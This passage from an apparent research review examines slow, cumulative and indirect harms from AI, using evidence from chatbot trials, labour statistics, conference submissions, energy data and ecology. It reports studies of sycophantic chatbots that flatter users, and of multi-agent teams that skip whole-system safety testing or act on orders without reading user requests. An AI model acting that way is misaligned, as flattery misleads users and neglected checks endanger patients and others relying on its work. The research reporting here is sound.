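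It is less clear that this attachment is harmful. After four weeks, the warmer versions made no measurable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than those who discussed politics. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) But their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had talked to the model only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. This last comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

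### Three weeks of flattery

In the sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues, each participant had one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Those assigned to an AI had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics where flattery would be risky, such as whether to end a friendship.

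By the end, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. However, they spent no less time with other people, and there was no significant effect on their intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. The group without AI didn't complete the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the satisfaction result compares only the two versions of the AI.

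The trial gives stronger evidence that the effects last than that they grow. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only participants' feeling that the AI understood them rose over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation was enough to make participants expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

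### Loss of skill

To measure how much skill people have lost by using AI, researchers need to know how well those people would perform now if they had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the skilling effect, λₜ, as the quality of people's unaided decisions at time *t*, after repeated assistance, minus the quality the same people would have achieved if they had never been assisted. A negative λₜ means that AI has made them worse at the task.

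The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can develop into fatal cancer if missed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at several centres before and after AI assistance became routine. In procedures without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

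But the study was observational. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. If the doctors had lost skill, one would also expect them to find fewer adenomas per procedure and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly. *Brainrot* (2026) takes the study as proof of harm and mentions that the researchers randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without AI. That would help to measure what AI adds to a procedure, but to estimate λₜ, they would have had to assign some doctors to months of work with AI and others to months without it.

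Randomised experiments show a more immediate harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had an AI assistant and then lost it performed worse, and gave up more often, than those who never had one. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers, in which those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors.

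These experiments were too short to show whether the loss grows with months of use or disappears after a day's practice. The loss also seems to vary with how people use the assistant. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

### Why AI helps some learners and not others

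AI tutors can also help people learn. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their results improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes' results, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be negligible or very large.

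Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the examinations. About a fifth of the enrolled pupils also dropped out of the data. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record trial plans and results, lists 1,423 pupils followed from start to finish.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes an earlier study in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students like a tutor reduced the harm but did not remove it.

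The two studies tested different pupils and tools, so it is not certain why their results differ, but supervision is a plausible reason. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson, pupils worked in pairs, and only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get the answer. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports gains, in courses where instructors built AI tools for problems they noticed in their own classes. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, which describes an experiment with more than 6,000 American pupils, argues that AI tutoring works only if students use it to reason through mistakes rather than to avoid effort.

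If so, the same model could raise results in one school and lower them in another, and a developer that tested only the model couldn't tell which. None of these trials shows that harm builds up from one term to the next. Few of the classes in the 19-university trial used their tools a second or third time, so that trial can't show whether the benefits last either.

### How an average can hide a harmed minority

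Suppose a chatbot makes 95% of its users feel better by 0.1 standard deviations and the other 5% feel worse by a full standard deviation. The average effect is then an improvement of 0.045 standard deviations. A trial that reported only this average would show a tiny benefit or none, and would miss the harm to one user in twenty.

The Sierra Leone trial found a milder version of this pattern. Pupils gained an extra 0.195 for each standard deviation they were ahead at the start. On that trend, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, a pupil one below gained about 0.06, and the very weakest gained nothing.

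Kirk and colleagues tracked how each person's feelings changed and found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of developing dependency. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, it was one more in every 11. These changes in survey ratings are not diagnoses of addiction, but a test of average well-being would have missed them.

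Rare harms are even harder to find. If nobody in a trial of 2,000 people has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 in 1,000, or 750,000 people in a service with 500 million users. Searching for vulnerable groups, by contrast, can produce false alarms. Researchers who check twenty subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one even if the AI harms nobody. It helps to name the groups in advance, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. They found no sign that flattery had a greater effect on people with weaker social networks or more agreeable personalities.

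### Teams of agents

Harm can also appear when several AI systems work together, even if each would behave well alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost.

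The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The test set contained 28 patients with sepsis, so the teams missed about 16 or 17 more. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 for two older or smaller models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

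Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished its own module, but the teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger when they found one. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. That figure is less certain because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, and the AI model that labelled them had information about how each run ended. On the news task, the explanation held up consistently for only one model.

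The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system. This raised the teams' score on the sepsis task by an average of 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The experiments covered only Anthropic's models, and the researchers chose both programming jobs because earlier work had found a gap there. The results show that teams can be much less safe than their members, but not how often this happens.

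Agents that serve different people have a further difficulty, because they don't share a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with 77 scenarios where users compete for a computing budget, clinic appointments, a group booking or a place in a software release. In all four settings, groups with one agent per user did worse than a single agent serving everyone. In the computing scenarios, groups running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

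In the group bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams of agents did. The request nearly always went to the agent responsible for ordering, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before reading it.

Different settings needed different fixes:

| Setting | Fix | Result with Claude Opus 5 |
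|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | A lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable work first | Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent |
| Clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, before ending the call | Success rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent |
| Group booking | A lead agent with sole control of checkout | 47% of failed runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% without the fix |
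| Group booking | A block on checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73% of failed runs succeeded on a second try |

Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict, and many of the failures were wasted resources rather than injuries. Their fixes also depend on someone having authority over the shared system. When agents belonging to strangers meet on a public website, there may be nobody who can appoint a lead.

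### What a pre-release test could catch

| Harm | Does it build up? | Could a test before release catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to a chatbot | Yes, over four weeks | Yes, but only with repeated conversations |
| Preferring a flattering AI's advice | It appears early and persists | Yes, and one conversation gives some warning |
| Loneliness | Not shown for the average user | Only if the effect appears within weeks |
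| Loss of skill | Immediate loss shown, long-term loss disputed | The immediate loss, yes |
| Poorer learning | Not shown, and some learners gain | Only in a trial that includes the teaching |
| Unsafe decisions by agent teams | They come from interaction, not repetition | Yes, by testing teams as well as single agents |

A developer can afford the trials of individual users. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group, or 400 for an effect of 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour plus a $10 bonus. If each of the twelve sessions took 20 minutes, paying two groups of 400 at that rate would cost less than $50,000, not counting staff.

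Time is a greater obstacle, because studies can lag behind the models in use. Google updated the tutor's model six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A developer could instead use simulated users to check within hours whether a model becomes more flattering over many sessions. Li and colleagues recommend varying the order of disclosures and the memory settings in such tests, but they warn that a simulated user's distress is not evidence about people.

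Agent teams are quicker to test than repeated AI use because the tests need no human participants. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 scenarios. Running every arrangement of agents in them once takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another, but a developer could do many at the same time. The developer couldn't test every team its customers might build, but it could check whether the set-up it recommends is less safe than a single agent.

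*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety assessments should cover psychological harm but not systemic harm, which it says current methods can't handle. The trials fit that division fairly well. They can measure how a chatbot affects its user over a month, but not what happens to a profession whose members rely on AI for ten years. Developers couldn't delay a release that long, so any evidence about such effects will have to come from monitoring after release.

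## Observed effects on work, institutions and the environment

Economists, conferences and regulators already do some of that monitoring by tracking hiring, submissions and security breaches, so they can observe harm that adds up across many ordinary uses. This evidence mainly helps estimate the size of slow harms (*H*), but it is hard to tell how much of a change AI caused.

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI to half a country, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it. The crudest approach compares society before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but this mixes AI's effects with those of everything else that changed, including interest rates and the end of the pandemic. A better method compares the change in a group that AI affects strongly with the change in a group it affects little. The second group shows what would have happened without AI, provided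 that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied this method to the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

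The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than other young people. The decline was concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people mostly had Claude do tasks for them rather than help with them. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

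Other findings make it doubtful that AI caused the whole gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the figure to 9 points. It is unclear which figure is better. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, the 18-point figure includes the effect of that damage as well as any effect of AI. But if AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

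Jobs exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic, so some of the decline was a return to normal. But by November 2022 they were already back to roughly their earlier relative level, and they then fell about 17 points below it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call it flawed to attribute the decline to AI, and suggested to Brynjolfsson and colleagues that rising interest rates might be responsible. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate, though the available measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries.

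The most serious doubt is about the sample, which has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but only about 2 points in a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and say they don't estimate a causal effect.

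The 19% is also a relative gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and then five who would have become programmers work in shops instead. Employment is now 95 in one group and 105 in the other, which is a gap of 9.5% by the same calculation, although only five people took different jobs and nobody is out of work. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

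French data show a similar change in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' AI use. By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounted to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But young people also left these jobs less often, and the number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23%.

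Those two declines can nearly cancel out. If an exposed occupation began with 1,000 hires and 1,000 departures a year, it would now have 720 hires and 770 departures, a net loss of only 50 jobs. People already in the occupation are fairly safe, but 280 fewer people are hired each year. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The comparison may also be too weak to detect a difference. A survey by Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, so many of the other firms were using it too.

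Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left or lost jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could replace people, and from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI were the main cause, one would expect hiring to fall more in the jobs where it could replace people.

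| Country | People and outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment of full-time workers aged 22–25 at one payroll company's clients | More and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall |
| France | Permanent hires aged 21–29 | More and less exposed occupations | Down 28%, compared with 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate at ages 15–29 | Jobs open to replacement and jobs with low exposure | Down 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 |
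| Sweden | Employment at ages 22–25, whole workforce | Occupations within the same employer | 6.5% relative fall |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The Canadian group includes teenagers, so a shortage of casual work in shops and restaurants could reduce hiring in low-exposure jobs and hide a decline in graduate recruitment. A hiring rate can also hold steady in a shrinking occupation, because the numbers of hires and workers fall together. Canada also had tariffs and large swings in immigration, which may have hurt low-exposure jobs more. Hiring in coding jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

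The Bank of Canada found more cause for concern when it used Labour Force Survey data to examine how easily unemployed people found work. Since 2019, their chances have worsened in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. But that period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots can't explain the whole change.

The Swedish result in the table may be the most useful for settling the question. The registers cover the entire workforce, which avoids the American sampling problem, and comparing within each employer removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that a weaker economy explains most of the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements, but that there remains a smaller decline specific to young people in exposed occupations. The Swedish figure of 6.5% is about a third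 of the American one, although the Swedish data end a year earlier.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, using the résumés of 65 million American workers. According to ProMarket, junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms while senior employment hardly changed. This comparison reflects actual use more closely than estimates of which tasks AI could do, but the firms that chose to adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

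Together, the studies suggest that AI has probably made some occupations harder to enter, though the effect could be anywhere from slight to serious. They don't show mass unemployment. AI could also create jobs by raising productivity and hence demand for labour, and the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the net effect as still uncertain. Any lasting harm may come later, if firms run short of experienced staff because too few people were trained.

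### Overloaded institutions

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its previous two editions each drew about 800 submissions, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). By November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions. If each paper needs three reviews, the number of reviews has grown from about 2,400 to about 5,000, while the number of people able to check a difficult proof has presumably grown much less.

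Each paper written with a model's help may be harmless on its own. A model that helps someone write a correct proof is working as its developer intended, and the proof would pass a test of the model's output. The harm arises only when many papers arrive together and compete for the same reviewers.

Unlike the Florida Everglades, STOC has a committee that is responsible for the cumulative effect of submissions and can act on it. The committee believes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It therefore limited each author to five submissions and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has also decided to limit submissions to 20 papers per author, or one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field.

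These defences also have drawbacks. STOC hid authors' names from reviewers in 2026, a common way to stop reputation from influencing their judgment, but submissions for 2027 are public and carry names. ICLR's stricter limit applies to newcomers, some of whom will have two good papers. Any estimate of the harm from overload should include what institutions give up to cope with it.

It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused, or how much of it is harmful. The rules changed in the same year that the number of papers rose, and making submissions public may have attracted or deterred authors. AI also helps people prove real theorems, so some of the additional papers are probably valuable. Comparing branches of the field where AI helps a lot with branches where it helps little would better isolate AI's contribution. A conference could test whether reviewing has become worse by sending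 some papers to two separate committees and measuring how often they disagree, as the machine-learning conference NeurIPS did in 2014 and 2021.

Worthless AI-generated security reports have burdened curl, a free data-transfer program maintained by a small team. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated text of no value and that only about 5% of all reports identified a genuine flaw. Stenberg ended the project's cash rewards in January 2026, which also stopped payments to honest researchers.

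### Many small attacks

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily average rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Companies already list cyberattacks as a danger, but they can easily miss harm spread across many separate breaches, as in Japan. If each breach cost its victim $1.2 million, the total for those 16 days would be about $1 billion, but each breach would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident.

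The reports can't establish whether AI was involved in many of the breaches, as people in Japan think, because victims seldom know what tools an intruder used. A newly discovered flaw in popular software could also cause a sudden increase, and one breach at a supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file separate reports. To find out whether AI was involved, investigators would need to check comparable samples of attacks from the spring and the autumn for signs of automation.

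Developers have better evidence about attackers who use their services. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described one criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Seventeen payments of $500,000 would total $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. Anthropic could tell from its logs that the criminal used AI, but not how many of the 17 the criminal could have attacked without it. If the criminal had downloaded a model and run it privately, Anthropic would have had no logs.

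The Japanese figures are good evidence that attacks can add up to a serious problem even when none is a disaster, but weaker evidence that AI was responsible. A developer could learn more by tracking how many successful attacks its model contributes to, as well as assessing whether the model could enable a very large one.

### Disinformation in the 2024 elections

Diffuse harms can also fall short of predictions. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which dozens of countries voted, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. It warned that AI had made false content much easier to produce. The predicted harm was typical of an accumulative threat, with many independent actors producing false content and voters no longer able to tell what was real.

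AI-generated fakes did appear during the 2024 elections. Voters in New Hampshire, for example, received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. But researchers found far fewer fakes than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections.

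Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that in half of the cases nobody had intended to deceive. Some campaigns had used AI to translate speeches or make cheap advertisements. They argue that most of the deceptive fakes would have been easy to make without AI, by mislabelling an old photograph or hiring an impersonator. The prediction of harm from election deepfakes was based on the assumption that misinformation was limited mainly by the supply of false content, but getting people to see and believe it was harder than making it.

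These studies count conspicuous fakes, so they share a weakness with assessments that look for single incidents. They could miss thousands of small fakes in private messages, or a general loss of confidence in real evidence. For example, a count of deepfakes would not include Donald Trump's false claim in August 2024 that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. To measure AI's effect on an election result, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar voters who were and weren't exposed to AI-generated content, and nobody had such data for a whole election.

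Even so, the forecast of a flood of fake pictures was wrong for 2024, which should lower confidence in other predictions that rest on a plausible mechanism and a large number of users. It also partly supports OpenAI's decision a few months later to stop treating persuasion as a tracked danger. The support is limited because fake pictures are a different danger from a chatbot that argues with a voter, and later trials found that such conversations could shift people's preferences between candidates.

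### Energy use and rebound

Data centres' electricity use is easier to attribute than effects on voting because it is metered. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments.

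Each ordinary use of AI takes very little electricity. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. If a billion people each made ten such requests a day, they would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a five-hundredth of the electricity used by data centres. Training, video and agents that work for hours use much more, so text requests are a poor guide to AI's total footprint.

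Google also said that the energy per request had fallen 33-fold in a year. Whether such gains reduce total energy use depends on *rebound*, the extra use that follows when something becomes more efficient. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, after better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If a task comes to need half as much energy and people then do it 50% more often, total use falls to 75% of its old level. The saving is 25% instead of the expected 50%, so the rebound is one half. If people did the task more than twice as often, total use would rise.

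Rebound is difficult to establish for AI because demand would have grown anyway. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before, but that doesn't show how much they would have used if the chips and models had not improved. Researchers would need to measure how much more people use AI when it becomes cheaper, for instance by offering similar customers different prices.

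AI's indirect effects on emissions, through what people do with it, could be several times as large as its direct ones. The International Energy Agency estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. It expected data centres to emit 300 million tonnes by then, or 500 million if AI grew very fast, so the potential savings are roughly three to five times the direct emissions. But the savings are a scenario, and the agency cautioned that nothing yet ensured such wide adoption and that rebound effects could reduce them.

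AI can also increase emissions indirectly. When Microsoft announced a contract with ExxonMobil in 2019, it said its cloud and machine-learning technology could help the company expand production in Texas and New Mexico by up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day. If all of that were oil, burning it would release almost 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 4% of the emissions from all the world's data centres. The net effect would be smaller if other producers would otherwise have supplied some of the oil.

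For some uses of AI, it is unclear whether emissions will rise or fall. Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016) estimated in *Help or Hindrance?* that automated vehicles could cut energy use and emissions from road transport by almost half or nearly double them, depending mainly on how much more people travelled. Harb and colleagues (2018) imitated a self-driving car by giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because people sent the chauffeur on errands. The trial was too small and short to predict a country's behaviour, but it shows how extra travel could outweigh the savings from more efficient vehicles.

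The indirect effects are therefore probably larger than the direct ones, at least potentially, but nobody has shown whether they help or harm the climate overall. The savings and the extra emissions show up in the fuel bills of AI developers' customers. To work out AI's share, researchers would have to compare similar factories, farms or households that do and don't use AI.

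## Ecological experiments and models of indirect effects

Ecologists can measure indirect effects by putting spiders in some cages in a field, leaving them out of others, and seeing what happens to the grasshoppers and the plants. Some ecologists have concluded from such experiments and from models that indirect effects in nature are often at least as large as direct ones. If that were true of complex systems in general, it would be a reason to expect a high *H*, the share of expected harm from AI that is indirect or cumulative.

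### Spiders, grasshoppers and goldenrod

Spiders eat grasshoppers, which eat grasses and broad-leaved plants such as goldenrod. The spiders affect the grasshoppers directly and the goldenrod indirectly, through the grasshoppers.

Spiders can harm grasshoppers without eating any. In experiments that Preisser, Bolnick and Benard (2005), in *Scared to Death?*, describe, ecologists glued the spiders' mouthparts shut. More grasshoppers still died than in cages without spiders, because they moved from the grasses to broad-leaved plants, where they were safer but got less energy. Ecologists call this a *non-consumptive* effect, since the predator doesn't consume the prey. The term is easy to confuse with "indirect", but the two words answer different questions, and the spiders can have all four combinations:

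| | By eating grasshoppers | By frightening them |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct effect, on grasshoppers** | Spiders kill some of them. | The survivors eat poorer food, and more of them die. |
| **Indirect effect, on plants** | Fewer grasshoppers are left to eat the plants. | Grasshoppers eat less grass and more goldenrod. |

The effect on plants also appears outside cages. *A skewed literature* (Peacor, Dorn and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of studies that began with 40-day experiments in enclosures. Spiders that sit and wait for prey drove grasshoppers off the grasses, which then came to dominate the vegetation. Three-year experiments gave the same result. Ecologists then surveyed 15 fields and found that the kind of spider in each field, sit-and-wait or hunting, best explained the differences in plants between fields. The total mass of grasshoppers did not vary in the same way, so the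 spiders probably affected the plants mainly by changing what the grasshoppers ate.

### What happened on 23 rocky shores

Establishing how large indirect effects usually are takes more than one good example. Rocky shores suit this work because animals and seaweeds compete for limited space on the rock, and an ecologist can remove one species and watch what replaces it. Menge (1995), in *Indirect Effects in Marine Rocky Intertidal Interaction Webs*, reanalysed experiments from 23 such habitats. For each habitat, Menge drew a web of the species that strongly affected one another and traced how a change in one species could reach the rest.

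The webs contained 565 indirect effects. The most common type, at 35%, was *keystone predation*, in which a predator eats a species that would otherwise crowd out its neighbours. For example, a sea star that eats mussels leaves room for barnacles and seaweed. Another 25% were *apparent competition*, in which two prey species harm each other by feeding the same predator.

Indirect effects accounted for about 40% of the change that followed the ecologists' interventions (range 24% to 61%). If direct effects made up the rest, they were typically about one and a half times as large as indirect effects, and were smaller only towards the top of that range.

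Shores with more species had more indirect effects, but they also had more strong direct interactions, so the share of change caused by indirect effects stayed the same.

The 40% estimate covers one kind of habitat. Menge left out weak interactions and had little information about behaviour, so effects like the grasshoppers' change of diet are mostly missing. The ecologists also manipulated consumers more often than the species at the bottom of the food web. But they physically changed these communities and recorded the results, so this is the most direct test of the claim.

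### Fear compared with consumption

Many ecologists cite the meta-analysis by Preisser and colleagues as evidence that a predator's non-lethal effects can outweigh the effects of killing. It combined 166 studies from 49 publications, each of which had measured at least two of three effects: fear, consumption, and the predator's total effect. On average, the effect of fear alone was 63% as large as the total effect (95% confidence interval 55% to 71%), and the effect of consumption alone was 51% as large (43% to 59%).

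These percentages add up to 114 because each gives the size of one effect relative to the total effect, not its share of a whole. Suppose fear raises a prey population by half a unit and consumption lowers it by one unit. The total effect is a fall of half a unit, so the effect of fear is 100% as large as the total and the effect of consumption is 200% as large.

In food chains with three levels, such as spiders, grasshoppers and plants, the effect of fear on the prey's food was 85% (71% to 97%) as large as the predator's total effect, while the effect of predators eating prey was only 33% as large. The 85% figure is less certain because it comes from 30 measurements in 14 publications.

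None of these numbers measures how indirect effects compare with direct ones. In a three-level chain, predators affect the plants by frightening or eating the grasshoppers, so both effects are indirect. The 85% means that predators affected their prey's food mainly by frightening the prey. In the two-level chains, both effects usually act on the prey directly. The exceptions are 42 studies in which fear of one predator exposed the prey to another. For example, small fish called darters hide from bass among rocks, where crayfish eat them.

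The effects of fear may spread further along a food chain than the effects of killing, because a predator can eat only some of its prey but can change the behaviour of all of them. In one experiment, bluegill sunfish retreated into vegetation when largemouth bass were present. All the adult sunfish survived, so an ecologist who counted only deaths would have found no effect on them. But the water fleas they had been eating in the open water became much more numerous.

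The evidence is weaker for the claim that fear matters at least as much as consumption for the prey themselves. Preisser and colleagues also used a measure that scales each effect by the variability of the results. On that measure, consumption had the stronger effect on prey (2.00 compared with 1.27 for fear), though fear had the stronger effect on the prey's food (1.24 compared with 0.54 for consumption). *Consumptive effects are stronger but more variable than non-consumptive effects* (Kramer, Lajeunesse and Flock, 2021) later combined 1,126 measurements from 182 studies and found that consumption harmed prey about twice as much as fear did.

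They also found that the predators' total effect was smaller than the effect of consumption on prey that could not defend themselves. Suppose a predator would kill 40 out of 100 unsuspecting animals. If the animals become wary, it might kill only 20, while another 10 die because they spend less time feeding, for a total of 30 deaths. Someone who measured the two effects in separate experiments would add 40 and 10 and get 50.

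### From cages to wild populations

Most of this research took place in laboratories, tanks and cages. Sheriff, Peacor and colleagues (2020), in *Non-consumptive predator effects on prey population size*, searched for studies of whether fear changes the number of prey, rather than their behaviour or health. They found ten, all in highly controlled settings. A frightened animal may eat less, which may lead it to have fewer young, which may reduce the population, but the effect can shrink at each step. If fewer young are born, for instance, each may get more food and be more likely to survive.

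Peacor and colleagues counted more than 4,000 studies of the effects of fear published between 1990 and 2018. About four-fifths looked only at how prey changed their behaviour, bodies or life cycles. Of the rest, 349 examined the consequences for the prey's health, reproduction or numbers. Only 26 of these tried to explain a pattern in an undisturbed natural population, and only three of the 26 dealt with prey numbers. Another 275 studies examined indirect effects on other species, and 35 of them tried to explain a natural pattern.

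Experiments can mislead when they are too short for slow feedback to develop, or too small to include processes that work across a landscape. Davidson, Avgar and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated framework for unifying our understanding of nonconsumptive predation risk effects*, acknowledge that one could call research on these effects "largely hypothetical". In their model, adding predators could increase the harm from fear a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how many predators were already there.

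Scott Peacor is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent. They show that ecologists became confident about a long chain of effects after testing mainly its first steps. This doesn't show that fear has little effect in the wild.

### Adding up every path

The strongest claims that indirect effects dominate come from models, many of which use the same mathematics to add up the effects along every possible path between species.

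Take the flow of energy through an ecosystem. Let *G* be a matrix, a table of numbers in which each entry gives the share of the energy passing through one species that goes directly to another. Multiplying *G* by itself gives the shares that arrive in exactly two steps. For each possible intermediary, it multiplies the share the intermediary receives by the share it passes on, and then adds up the results. *G*³ does the same for three steps. The total flow is

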